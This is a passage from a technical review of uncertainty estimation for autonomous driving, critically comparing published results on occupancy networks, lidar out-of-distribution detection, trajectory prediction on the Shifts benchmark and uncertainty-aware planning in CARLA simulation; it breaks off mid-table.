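### Occupancy networks and corrupted cameras

An occupancy network labels fixed blocks of space around the car, so its predictions can be compared across sampling passes without matching. Heidrich and colleagues used this task to compare uncertainty estimates from the feature density of a single network with those from MC dropout and ensembles. They trained on clean nuScenes images and tested whether a scene's average uncertainty was higher when faults such as snow, fog, motion blur or a missing camera corrupted the images. In a separate test, they corrupted only the front camera and checked whether uncertainty rose in the affected region.

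| Uncertainty score | AUROC, corrupted scenes | Clean scenes flagged at 95% detection | AUROC, corrupted region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, single network | 0.54 | 95% | 0.50 |
| Entropy, MC dropout with five passes | 0.63 | 87% | 0.51 |
| Entropy, ensemble of five | 0.70 | 75% | 0.55 |
| Feature density | 0.80 | 56% | 0.58 |

Even with feature density, a threshold that catches 95% of the corrupted scenes would also flag more than half of the clean ones. No method could reliably locate the fault, so a vehicle could use such a score as weak evidence that something is wrong with its cameras, but not to decide which part of the scene to distrust. Heidrich and colleagues scored the sampled methods by total entropy, so the table does not show how well these methods would have done if scored by mutual information.

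The methods rank differently on calibration. When Heidrich and colleagues adjusted the temperature for each scene according to its uncertainty, their method had an ECE of 0.020 on clean data and 0.017 on corrupted data, while the rescaled ensemble had 0.015 and 0.017. The ensemble also had a better NLL on corrupted data (0.246 against 0.282) and was slightly more accurate. Heidrich and colleagues claim better calibration than both common baselines, but their results show at best a tie with the rescaled ensemble, and their calibration comparison does not include MC dropout.

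The ECE values on clean data are probably somewhat optimistic, because Heidrich and colleagues tuned the adjustment on the same validation data. They may also be a poor measure of calibration on the objects that matter, because most of the grid's 640,000 blocks are empty air and the single network's mIoU was only about 0.21.

### Unknown objects in lidar scans

Lidar segmentation assigns a class to each laser point. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs*, Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner (2025) tested segmentation on SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with labelled points. They left objects such as bins, placards and animals out of training and checked whether these received higher uncertainty than the 19 known classes.

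The method describes each class by Gaussian distributions over the network's internal features. It treats the Gaussians' means and variances as uncertain, samples them 20 times, and classifies the point with each sample. The entropy of the 20 predicted classes is the epistemic uncertainty. The method is Bayesian only in the final classifier and keeps the rest of the network fixed.

| Method | AUROC | Familiar points flagged at 95% detection |
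|---|---|---|
| Single network, softmax | 0.704 | 76% |
| MC dropout, entropy | 0.736 | 76% |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 0.730 | 76% |
| Gaussian classifier, one version | 0.876 | 49% |
| Gaussian classifier, 20 versions | 0.911 | 40% |

Sampling whole networks barely helped. Most of the improvement came from replacing the softmax classifier with Gaussians, and sampling the Gaussians added a smaller gain. In a scan with 50,000 familiar points, the best method would still wrongly flag 20,000 as unknown. All 20 versions can also classify an unknown object as "car", in which case the uncertainty is zero.

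The ensemble's entropy was high along borders between road and terrain, where the noise is aleatoric, and in one scene it missed a placard completely. Mutual information, which measures disagreement between the networks, might have avoided the false alarms at the borders. Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner argue that mutual information is undefined for inputs unlike the training data, because class probabilities are meaningless there. But it can be computed for any input, so they could have tested it.

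*Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR Scene Semantic Segmentation* (Shojaei Miandashti, Zou and Mehltretter, 2024), an earlier study from the same university, reports much better detection. Its method flagged points whose features were too far from every class. It found 97.6% of the unknown points and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the familiar ones. The later study ignored image pixels without a laser return, and the earlier one does not mention doing so, which may explain part of the gap. The reported precision of 0.967 is misleading because it matches a test with equal numbers of unknown and familiar points. If 1% of the points were unknown, the same detection rates would give a precision of about 23%. The paper compares its method with an ensemble only on example images.

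### Unknown objects as whole detections

A planner reacts to whole objects rather than single points or pixels. *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving* (Hammam, 2026) studies a single-camera network that outlines each object and estimates its distance. A variational module adds learned randomness to the network's intermediate features rather than its weights. Like an evidential network, the network outputs a positive number for each class, and these numbers sum to the total evidence.

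Hammam trained the network only on Cityscapes, without any unknown objects, then tested it on Lost and Found, a set of street scenes with unexpected obstacles, and measured how far apart the scores of known and unknown objects were. With the smaller of two backbones, the distance was 1.3 for an ordinary network, 0.9 for an existing evidential network, 5.2 for the new network's entropy and 7.1 for its total evidence. Entropy separated correct from incorrect predictions on Cityscapes better than total evidence did (4.9 against 4.2). These results support using one score to detect unfamiliar objects and another to detect likely errors.

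These distances do not give a false-alarm rate, because stretching the scale of a score increases the distance without improving detection. The comparison also did not include MC dropout or ensembles. It covers only objects that the network outlined, so a wardrobe that the network fails to outline has no score.

Filtering out uncertain detections can also remove real objects that the network found. Hammam discarded detections with a certainty below 60%, which raised average precision on Cityscapes from 45.1% to 57.2% and lowered recall only from 39.4% to 37.5%. On familiar streets, most of the discarded detections were false. But unknown objects also tend to have low certainty, so the same filter could delete a real obstacle from the planner's input.

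## Does uncertainty rise when trajectory predictors meet unfamiliar traffic?

Planners need to know where other cars will be in a few seconds, which trajectory predictors estimate from the recent movements of nearby road users and usually a map. In the main public test across cities, ensembles' errors were about a quarter larger in unfamiliar places and weather, but their uncertainty scores hardly distinguished those scenes from familiar ones. Later methods rank errors well or detect unfamiliar scenes somewhat better, but no single score in these tests did both.

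### Several futures can be right

Suppose a car waits at a T-junction without indicating. A good predictor should output a path to the left and a path to the right, each with a probability of 0.5. The paths may end 20 metres apart, and more recordings of the junction wouldn't narrow that gap, because they would confirm the odds without showing which way this driver will turn. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) gives the same example as a case of aleatoric uncertainty.

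Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the predicted paths and their probabilities are right. Differences between sampled networks' predictions can reveal it, but pooling all the networks' paths and measuring their spread cannot distinguish these differences from the spread caused by a fork in the road, where a vehicle could go either way.

### Displacement errors

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted positions $s_t$ and the true positions $s_t^*$ over $T$ time steps. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

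$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert s_t - s_t^* \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert s_T - s_T^* \rVert$$

If a forecast is wrong by 0.2, 0.6, 1.2, 2 and 3 metres at one, two, three, four and five seconds, its average displacement error (ADE) is 1.4 metres and its final displacement error (FDE) is 3 metres.

Scoring a predictor that outputs several paths requires a rule for combining their errors. The minimum ADE (minADE) uses only the error of the path closest to the true one, while the weighted ADE averages the errors of all paths, weighted by their predicted probabilities. The FDE has the same two versions. Suppose the car at the junction is equally likely to end up 10 metres to the left or right of the centre line.

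| Forecast | Minimum FDE | Weighted FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right, 0.5 each | 0 m | 10 m |
| One path straight ahead | 10 m | 10 m |

The weighted error does not favour the correct forecast, although the path straight ahead leaves the road. If each endpoint varies sideways by about a metre, the wrong forecast scores slightly better, at 10.0 metres against 10.4. The minimum error, by contrast, ignores the probabilities, so a network can lower it by spreading its paths widely.

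Malinin and colleagues therefore introduced a corrected negative log-likelihood (cNLL). It places a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one metre around each predicted position and weights each path $d$ by its probability $c_d$:

$$\text{cNLL} = -\ln \sum_d c_d \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}\big(s_t^*;\, s_t^{(d)}, I\big) - T \ln 2\pi$$

A single, perfectly accurate path scores zero. In an example like the one above, the two-path forecast scored about 1 and the middle path about 51.

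### The Shifts benchmark

The Shifts vehicle-motion dataset contains 600,000 ten-second scenes that the Russian company Yandex recorded with its self-driving fleet in six places. A predictor receives the first five seconds and a map, then outputs up to five paths for the next five seconds and one uncertainty score for the whole forecast. The training set has 388,406 scenes from Moscow in dry weather. The test set has 26,865 similar scenes and 9,939 shifted ones from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some in rain, sleet or snow.

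Both baselines adapt robust imitative planning, which plans with an ensemble. One (cloning) uses a recurrent network that imitates recorded driving, and the other (flow) uses a more flexible generative model.

Malinin and colleagues measure how well uncertainty ranks errors with the area under the error-retention curve (R-AUC). One replaces the forecasts with the true paths, starting with the most uncertain, and records how the average error over the whole set falls. A lower area is better. Unlike AUSE, R-AUC also improves when the forecasts themselves do. A random order gives half the average error, so dividing by that value roughly separates ranking from accuracy. (The ratio also depends on how unequal the errors are.)

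| Predictor | Weighted ADE, familiar | Weighted ADE, shifted | R-AUC | R-AUC relative to random order | AUROC for shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one network | 1.10 m | 1.41 m | 0.293 | 50% | 0.528 |
| Cloning, ensemble of five | 1.03 m | 1.30 m | 0.258 | 48% | 0.521 |
| Flow, one network | 1.55 m | 1.88 m | 0.458 | 57% | 0.518 |
| Flow, ensemble of five | 1.42 m | 1.75 m | 0.411 | 55% | 0.509 |

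The scores ranked errors much better than chance, but using an ensemble of five networks improved the ranking only slightly. The ensemble's R-AUC for cNLL was lower than a single network's for cloning (10.6 against 12.9) but higher for flow (15.2 against 14.3).

Every predictor detected the shift at close to chance level. The labels may explain part of this, because they depend only on place and weather. A car driving straight along a dry road in Ann Arbor may look just like one in Moscow, and a predictor can rightly be confident about both. The familiar scenes were also harder than average, since Yandex deliberately included more scenes in which its prediction system had made mistakes.

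The choice of score probably mattered too. These scores average the networks' confidence in their paths, so they reflect total uncertainty rather than disagreement between networks. Malinin and colleagues suspect that high aleatoric uncertainty in all the scenes hid the shift. Their paper also tests ensembles that predict the type of precipitation in familiar and unfamiliar climates. In that task, mutual information, which measures disagreement, detected the shift with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for entropy, which measures total uncertainty. Total uncertainty was better for finding errors. The main comparison on vehicle motion has no equivalent measure of disagreement, so it is strong evidence against using total uncertainty to detect unfamiliar traffic but weaker evidence against ensembles in general.

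### Ranking errors and detecting shift

*Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset* (Pustynnikov and Eremeev, 2021) describes the runner-up in a competition on this benchmark. The model estimates uncertainty in a single pass with a Gaussian-process output layer, whose variance is meant to grow as an input's features move away from those of the training data. Its R-AUC for cNLL was 2.6, compared with 10.6 for the best baseline ensemble. But the new predictor was also far more accurate, which lowered the cNLL itself from 65.2 to 15.6, and relative to a random order the two R-AUC values are almost the same (34% and 32%). The model's AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution examples was only 0.54 on the competition's leaderboard, although Pustynnikov and Eremeev conclude that it can detect them.

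A fairer comparison keeps the predictor fixed and changes only the score. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, did this on the Shifts dataset with one accurate network. One of their scores, error regression, comes from a small extra network trained to predict the main network's error from the main network's internal features.

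| Score | R-AUC (weighted ADE) | AUROC for shift |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.536 | 0.500 |
| Feature density | 0.440 | 0.568 |
| Gaussian-process variance | 0.265 | 0.526 |
| Spread of the predicted distribution | 0.244 | 0.503 |
| Error regression | 0.232 | 0.523 |
| Perfect ranking of errors | 0.190 | – |

Error regression achieved 88% of the possible improvement over a random order when ranking errors, but it barely detected the shift. Feature density was the best at detecting the shift and the worst at ranking errors. Wiederer and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods together, which added only 0.14 milliseconds to each prediction. They left ensembles of their own network out of the comparison because of the computation required.

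Error regression also worked about as well in the new cities, with an R-AUC of 43% of the random value on familiar scenes and 44% on shifted ones. This may be because a fast car or a busy junction is hard to predict anywhere. A planner could use such a score to decide which forecasts need a wider margin, but not to detect that the car has left the conditions the predictor was trained on.

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, raised the AUROC on Shifts to 0.71 with a test that uses only movements the car has already observed:

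1. Split the observed path into an earlier and a later half.
2. Run the trained predictor's encoder, with its weights fixed, on the earlier half, and let an added decoder forecast the later half.
3. Compute the loss of this forecast and its gradient with respect to the input of the decoder's last layer.
4. Use the size of the gradient as the score. A large gradient means that the internal features would have to change a lot to fit the observed movement.

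The loss alone had an AUROC of only 0.51, so poor forecasts of the past did not help detect the shift. The gradient with respect to the encoder's output reached 0.60. That similar scores performed so differently suggests the method may need retuning for another predictor.

A test on Argoverse, another traffic dataset, supports this concern. De Vita and colleagues removed left turns, right turns or fast vehicles from the training data and then tried to detect them. The AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.79, but the gradients were often smaller for the unfamiliar movements, the reverse of the pattern on Shifts. They attribute the reversal to poor training on the reduced data. If the method were used in a car, there would be no way to tell in advance whether a large or a small gradient was the warning sign. Even on Shifts, the score orders 29% of random pairs wrongly, and they did not test whether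 it ranks forecast errors.

### Dropout and ensembles on the highway

*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, October 2026) directly compares MC dropout and ensembles on highway traffic. It extends a network that predicts a vehicle's acceleration and rate of turning instead of its position. A simple model of vehicle motion then converts these predictions into a path, which rules out impossible movements such as a car sliding sideways.

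Each network outputs a mean and a variance for acceleration and turning. Chugh and Dorn draw 16 random sequences from these distributions and compute a path for each. They repeat this for 20 dropout passes or five trained networks, then split the variance of the paths into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Most of the variance was aleatoric, and it grew quickly with time.

Training and testing used highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German highways, with three seconds of movement used to predict the next five.

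| | Original network | MC dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 0.56 m | 0.54 m | 0.44 m |
| FDE | 1.76 m | 1.79 m | 1.49 m |
| Correlation between uncertainty and error | – | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| True positions inside the 95% region | – | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| The same, after conformal calibration | – | 95.7% | 95.4% |

The ensemble was the most accurate, but predicting the noise may have helped more than averaging several networks. When Chugh and Dorn removed the noise outputs, an ensemble of five networks with the same design had an ADE of 0.65 metres, and one of five networks with different designs had an ADE of 0.58 metres. Neither beat the original network. However, the comparison does not include an individual network with noise outputs.

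With a correlation of about one third, a linear fit on uncertainty explains only 11% of the variation in error. The uncalibrated regions also appear far too small, even though the test traffic came from the same highways as the training data. Without the noise outputs, they were even worse, containing only 25% or 42% of the true positions, which supports the suspicion that a missing noise term hurt the sampled object detectors on nuScenes. These coverage figures are hard to reconcile with the calibration curves, which the paper describes as having coverage above the stated confidence at most levels and close to it near 95%.

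Conformal prediction corrected the coverage with a separate scaling factor for each time step, fitted on 685 held-out scenes. This widened the regions by an average of 17% for dropout and 34% for the ensemble. The 95% target applies to each time step separately, so the share of vehicles that stay inside the regions for the full five seconds can be lower.

These results show that sampled forecasts can need recalibration even on familiar roads, but they provide little evidence about city streets. Highway traffic mostly follows lanes in one direction, so a single average path with a region around it often summarizes the forecast reasonably well. At a T-junction, the average of a left turn and a right turn goes straight ahead. HighD also has no pedestrians or traffic lights, and Chugh and Dorn did not hold out any of the six locations for testing, so the corrected coverage may not carry over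 to a new city.

### Evidential prediction on urban data

The evidential network of Marvi and colleagues, which estimates uncertainty in one pass, allows for several distinct paths. They compared it with dropout and ensembles on Argoverse 2, a set of urban recordings. They sampled 30 paths for each road user and merged them by clustering so that no method benefited from having more attempts.

| Method | minADE | Weighted ADE | R-AUC (weighted ADE) | R-AUC relative to random order |
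|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.06 m | 2.91 m | 1.13 | 78% |
| MC dropout | 1.06 m | 3.44 m | 1.30 | 76% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.91 m | 3.20 m | 1.19 | 74% |
| Evidential positions | 0.83 m | 2.87 m | 1.09 | 76% |
| Evidential positions and path probabilities | 0.83 m | 2.98 m | 1.16 | 78% |

The evidential versions were the most accurate, and at 5.6 milliseconds per prediction they were almost nine times faster than sampling. But they did not rank errors better (last column). If Marvi and colleagues computed R-AUC as it is computed on Shifts, the evidential versions' lower values come almost entirely from better forecasts, and the ensemble ranked errors slightly better. On the older Argoverse 1, accuracy was also nearly tied, with a minADE of 0.60 metres for the full evidential network and 0.61 for the ensemble.

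The evidential network's clearest advantage was the calibration of its path probabilities. On Argoverse 1, their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.00 after rounding, compared with 0.04 for the ensemble and 0.05 for dropout.

Neither dataset served as a test of unfamiliar traffic, but an experiment on choosing training data gives some indirect evidence. Marvi and colleagues trained on half of Argoverse 2 and then added half of the remaining scenes. Choosing the most uncertain scenes lowered the minADE to 0.81 metres, compared with 0.85 for a random choice and 0.83 for training on everything. The uncertainty score was therefore useful for finding scenes from which the network could still learn. But the score also includes aleatoric uncertainty, so the experiment does not show that the epistemic part was responsible for the improvement.

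### Traffic rules as a prior

*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (Manas, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested a predictor in a new city. Its method, SHIFT, is unrelated to the Shifts benchmark. The network chooses among 415 fixed paths and has a Gaussian-process output layer, with an extra component for aleatoric uncertainty. It starts from a prior that encodes traffic rules, such as staying on the road and stopping at red lights, rather than from an arbitrary one.

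This prior comes from written rules. A language model converts each rule into a short program, which a person checks. The programs label the paths that obey the rules in each scene, and the network learns to predict those labels. The resulting distribution over the output weights becomes the prior for training on real movements. Recorded traffic can still override the prior, which matters because drivers sometimes break the rules.

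The table uses nuScenes data to compare the method with a simpler Gaussian-process network that has no rules. ADE is calculated for the most probable path.

| Trained in | Tested in | ADE, no rules | ADE, with rules | NLL, no rules | NLL, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Singapore | 4.43 m | 4.28 m | 3.31 | 3.23 |
| Boston | Singapore | 4.82 m | 4.48 m | 3.52 | 3.47 |
| Boston | Boston | 4.50 m | 4.27 m | 3.31 | 3.19 |
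| Singapore | Boston | 5.36 m | 4.97 m | 3.65 | 3.54 |

The rule-based network was more accurate in every case, but its errors still grew in a new city, by 5% in Singapore and 16% in Boston. The rules may not account for all of its advantage. With the full training set, removing them raised the network's ADE only from 4.15 to 4.22 metres, while the simpler network's ADE was 4.53 metres.

On that full dataset, the ECE was 0.02 for the rule-based network, 0.03 for the simpler one and 0.05 for a conventional one. Manas and colleagues did not test MC dropout or an ensemble, so their results don't show whether the method is better or worse than sampling. They also did not report ECE for the transfers between cities or measure whether uncertainty rose there. A worse NLL could reflect less accurate forecasts, poorer calibration or both.

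### Calibration in new cities

None of the results above includes coverage or calibration error in an unfamiliar city. The closest evidence comes from the experiment by Wiederer and colleagues, in which the predictor's weighted ADE was 20% higher on the shifted scenes (1.23 metres against 1.03). However, the spread of its predicted distribution distinguished shifted scenes from the others barely better than chance (AUROC 0.503). This suggests that the predictor understated its uncertainty in new conditions, although a much larger spread in a minority of scenes could have partly compensated for the higher error.

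The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) calls generalisation to new settings critical but still under-studied, and criticises benchmarks for usually assuming that perception input is free of errors. Shifts is more realistic in this respect because its positions come from a working perception system. But its creators removed scenes in which that system failed or reported impossible movements, such as two vehicles passing through each other. Snow and unfamiliar vehicles could make such failures more common, and a predictor in a moving car would have to forecast from whatever positions it received.

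## Does acting on uncertainty prevent collisions in simulation?

Finding out whether a warning or a cautious plan would have prevented a crash requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change its later sensor input. Recorded data cannot show this because the recording stays the same whatever the planner does. Most researchers run closed-loop tests in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving, where crashes do no real harm.

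In simulation, acting on uncertainty has prevented collisions with an obstacle and helped cars complete routes unlike those they were trained on. Few of these experiments show that epistemic uncertainty was responsible, because averaging several networks or driving more cautiously in general could produce much of the gain.

### Slowing down or stopping when unsure

The simplest way to act on uncertainty is to slow down or stop when it is high. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker et al., 2019) tested this rule with an end-to-end network that steered a simulated car from small greyscale camera images. The network's early layers were fixed and its late layers were Bayesian, with one version each for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), variational inference and MC dropout. All training data came from clear weather at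 noon.

The network chooses from a list of steering angles, and the car uses the most likely one. Averaging the angles could steer the car straight into an obstacle that half the sampled networks would pass on the left and half on the right. To detect such splits, the rule uses the decision confidence, which is the probability that a sampled network's angle $f^w(x)$ lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the chosen angle $a$:

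$$\eta = P\big(|f^w(x) - a| \le \varepsilon\big)$$

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Confidence below 0.6 | Brake and tell the operator to take over |
| Confidence from 0.6 to 0.7 | Slow down and alert the operator |
| Confidence of at least 0.7, but mutual information above 0.45 | Slow down |

If 13 of 20 sampled networks steer left and 7 steer right, the confidence is 0.65 and the car slows down.

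In the main test, the car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle in conditions the network had not been trained on. Without the rule, the variational version crashed in practically every run (an estimated probability of safety of 0.00). With the rule, the estimated probability of safety was 0.90. In conditions the network had been trained on, the car was safe in every run and issued no requests for the operator to take over.

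All these probabilities have an error margin of 0.05. The margin comes from a bound on the number of runs $n$ needed to keep the error below $\theta$, except with probability $\gamma$:

$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, both $\theta$ and $\gamma$ are 0.05. The first factor is then 200 and the logarithm of 40 is 3.689, so $n$ must exceed 737.8, which means 738 runs. Reducing the error to 0.01 requires 18,445 runs. Verifying a crash rate of a few in a thousand would require an error of 0.001, which takes over 1.8 million runs.

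The same bound applies to the decision confidence, with sampled networks in place of runs. With 50 samples, it limits the error to 0.19, which is larger than the gap between the two thresholds. The bound is conservative, and sampling only the late layers takes little compute, but a car that drew few samples could easily confuse a mild warning with a severe one.

The bound covers only random variation within the simulated scenario. Michelmore and colleagues first observed how uncertainty rose as the car drove towards the obstacle without the rule, then set thresholds to catch the same rise. The result therefore shows that a known rise in uncertainty can trigger the brakes in time, but not that the same thresholds would work for another obstacle or on another street.

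Michelmore and colleagues also did not test a simpler rule, such as stopping when a single network's softmax confidence was low. The car almost always crashed without a stopping rule, so any rule that stopped it would have scored well. The test in familiar conditions shows that the car did not stop everywhere. The gain from 0.00 to 0.90 therefore supports stopping when unsure, but it is weak evidence that the uncertainty has to be Bayesian.

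A second experiment measured steering alone, with no stopping rule. The car started about 10 metres before a roundabout and had to take the first exit without crossing set boundaries. Over all weather conditions, the probability of safety was 0.91 for variational inference and 0.766 for HMC, whose sampled networks varied so widely that the car left its path more often. MC dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather. Its score over all conditions was 0.58, or 0.87 with the rain runs excluded. If a third of the runs were in rain, these figures imply that the car never got through the roundabout safely in rain using MC dropout.

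Michelmore and colleagues suggest using low scores like this one to decide where to collect more training data. They do not report whether the dropout network's uncertainty rose in the rain, which is what matters for a stopping rule.

### Planning against disagreement

A car that stops whenever its predictions are uncertain will often fail to reach its destination. Robust imitative planning, which the Shifts baselines adapt, instead looks for a plan that several networks all rate as plausible. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) trains an ensemble on recorded expert driving. Given the sensor data $x$, network $k$ assigns a likelihood $q_k(y \mid x)$ to any plan $y$, a sequence of positions over the next few seconds. The likelihood is high if an expert would probably have driven that way.

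The planner then has to combine the networks' ratings. The worst-case objective judges each plan by its lowest rating, and the average objective uses the mean of the logarithms:

$$y_{\text{worst}} = \arg\max_y \min_k \log q_k(y \mid x), \qquad y_{\text{average}} = \arg\max_y \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log q_k(y \mid x)$$

Both versions add a term that rewards plans ending near the destination. High variance in the chosen plan's log-likelihood across the ensemble serves as a warning that the networks disagree about that plan.

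The following table gives invented log-likelihoods for three ways to enter an unfamiliar roundabout.

| Plan | Three networks | Best | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive across the island | 0, −9, −9 | 0 | −6 | −9 | 18 |
| Enter at full speed | −1, −1, −7 | −1 | −3 | −7 | 8 |
| Enter slowly | −4, −4, −3 | −3 | −3.7 | −4 | 0.2 |

A planner that used only the highest rating for each plan would drive across the island, because one network extrapolates badly and rates that plan very highly. The average objective picks the second plan and the worst-case objective picks the third. The average objective is also somewhat cautious because it averages the logarithms of the likelihoods, so a likelihood close to zero from one network makes a plan's average very low even if the other networks rate it highly.

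Filos and colleagues search for the best plan by adjusting it in small steps, following the gradient of its score, which takes time. Choosing from a library of 64 fixed plans was 20 times faster and worked equally well on familiar roads, but was of no use in unfamiliar scenes.

The first test compared the planned paths with real driving in nuScenes. The table gives the average distance in metres between the plan's last position and the real vehicle's.

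| Planner | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 8.22 | 8.91 |
| Ensemble, best case | 7.92 | 8.39 |
| Ensemble, average | 7.62 | 8.19 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 7.45 | 8.09 |

Averaging accounts for 78% of the improvement over a single network in Boston and 88% in Singapore, and using the worst case adds the rest. The test was not closed-loop, and Filos and colleagues could not choose how the data were split, so the test scenes may have been familiar.

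### Unfamiliar roads in CARNOVEL

Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a benchmark in CARLA, to test planners directly on unfamiliar roads. All the planners learned from expert driving in one simulated town, then drove on layouts they had never encountered, such as roundabouts, hills and turns that were not at right angles. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination without a collision or traffic violation. The table gives the success rate, with infractions per kilometre in brackets.

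| Task | One network | Ensemble, best case | Ensemble, average | Ensemble, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns | 74% (5.6) | 69% (7.9) | 84% (7.9) | 87% (4.9) |
| Busy town | 47% (8.5) | 51% (3.7) | 65% (5.9) | 63% (3.2) |
| Hills | 70% (6.9) | 75% (5.5) | 97.5% (0.3) | 87.5% (1.8) |
| Roundabouts | 20% (6.2) | 6% (6.8) | 38% (5.5) | 42% (4.3) |

The worst-case objective gave the best result on roundabouts, raising success from 20% to 42%, but the car still failed on most runs there. The average objective gave the best result on hills, raising success from 70% to 97.5%. A designer would have to choose one objective in advance, so a single car would not get both results.

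On abnormal turns, the average objective raised infractions from the single network's 5.6 per kilometre to 7.9, although more runs succeeded. The worst-case objective lowered infractions in all four tasks, but the figures are very noisy. On abnormal turns, its rate was 4.9 with a standard error of 3.6, while the single network's standard error was 4.1, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On roundabouts, a competing planner had 3.7 infractions per kilometre but completed 8% of its runs.

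### Disagreement, averaging or caution?

Filos and colleagues conclude that an explicit mechanism for epistemic uncertainty improves driving on unfamiliar roads. Comparison with their baselines partly tests this conclusion. Averaged over the four tasks, the success rate was 53% for a single network and, for ensembles, 50% with the best-case objective, 71% with the average objective and 70% with the worst-case objective.

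An ensemble alone was not enough, since the best-case planner used the same one and did no better than a single network. The plan also had to suit most or all of the networks. Further pessimism brought no consistent benefit, as the worst-case objective did better than the average objective on turns and roundabouts but worse on hills and in the busy town.

This pattern fits two explanations. The planner may succeed because it avoids plans on which the networks disagree, which would be a benefit of epistemic uncertainty. Or averaging may cancel random errors in the individual ratings, in which case a single, more accurate network would do as well. Filos and colleagues did not test a larger single network. They also did not report driving speeds, so slower driving overall could be part of the explanation.

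### Warnings four seconds before a crash

The alarm needs a separate test, because a planner can choose good plans without detecting when it is about to fail. For each method, Filos and colleagues collected 50 CARNOVEL scenes that ended in a crash and looked at its uncertainty four seconds before impact. They chose this interval to allow for a human driver's reaction time. At 50 km/h, a car covers 56 metres in four seconds, which is normally enough to stop.

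The ensemble's variance was a useful warning of the crash, but the single network's likelihood for its own plan was not. This is some of the more direct evidence that epistemic uncertainty is useful in driving, because the variance measures disagreement among the ensemble's networks. However, the comparison leaves out the ensemble's average likelihood, which might have worked as well as the variance. Filos and colleagues also give no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell how often such a car would stop unnecessarily.

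A variant of the planner uses the alarm to ask for help. Each time it makes a plan, it goes through these steps:

1. Compute the variance of the ensemble's ratings for the chosen plan.
2. If the variance is below a threshold, follow the plan.
3. Otherwise, request a plan from an expert and follow that instead.
4. Add the expert's plan to the training data and update the ensemble.

In the tests, CARLA's built-in autopilot acted as the expert. On the tasks where the original planner had done worst, the success rate rose with the number of expert plans. This is unsurprising, because the autopilot drove the difficult parts and the networks then trained on the roads that had been unfamiliar. Requesting plans at random moments might also have helped, but Filos and colleagues did not compare that with requesting them when the planner was uncertain. They warn that continual updating needs many examples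 and can make a network forget what it has learned.

### Keeping a distance from pedestrians

A planner can also leave more room around a pedestrian when the forecast is more uncertain. Nayak and Eskandarian's robot planner receives the total variance of three networks' pedestrian forecasts. It treats each pedestrian as a circle and adds one standard deviation of the predicted position to the radius. In the earlier example of three networks that forecast how far a pedestrian will have stepped into the road, noise alone would add 0.5 metres, and including the networks' disagreement would raise this to 0.96 metres.

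In the simulation, a robot with the dynamics of a small car crossed an area where 20 pedestrians followed recorded paths. When it used a single predicted path for each pedestrian and no margin for uncertainty, it hit someone. With the margin, it stayed at least 0.92 metres from everyone and took 20 seconds instead of 17.2.

This comparison seems to rest on one run with total uncertainty and one with none. A planner that used only the noise variance, or a fixed extra margin of half a metre, might also have avoided the collision. The pedestrians' movements were recorded, so they could not step aside for the robot as people often would.

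Larger margins can keep a robot from reaching its goal. Nayak and Eskandarian also tried a chance constraint, which requires the probability of a collision to stay below a set limit. It kept the robot more than two metres from everyone on average, but the robot reached its goal in only 60% of the runs. In a three-metre-wide corridor with two pedestrians, the robot at first found no acceptable path and reversed. It then passed them with 18 centimetres of clearance, slightly less than the 20 centimetres that Nayak and Eskandarian had defined as safe.

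Gains have been smaller in a test with a complete driving system. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into possible paths, to draw 128 candidates for each camera and lidar frame. A simple safety rule based on these candidates raised the driving score by 1.7% in CARLA. The candidates can differ because the road forks as well as because the model has had too little relevant training data, so the gain may not come from epistemic uncertainty.

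### Asking for advice during training

In reinforcement learning, a network learns to drive by trial and error in a simulator, with rewards for good driving and penalties for crashes. Developers can use epistemic uncertainty to choose what the network practises. The trained network may then drive more safely without estimating its uncertainty on the road.

Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a car to cross junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator. The network controls only the car's speed and has several output heads on a shared encoder. A rule-based expert program, which knows the true position of every vehicle, takes over for five steps when the heads' reward predictions differ unusually widely or when the chosen action has highly variable outcomes.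 The car must then drive alone for at least five more steps. The expert is not available in the final test.

| Training | Success, dense traffic | Success, maximum traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 67.0% | 55.3% |
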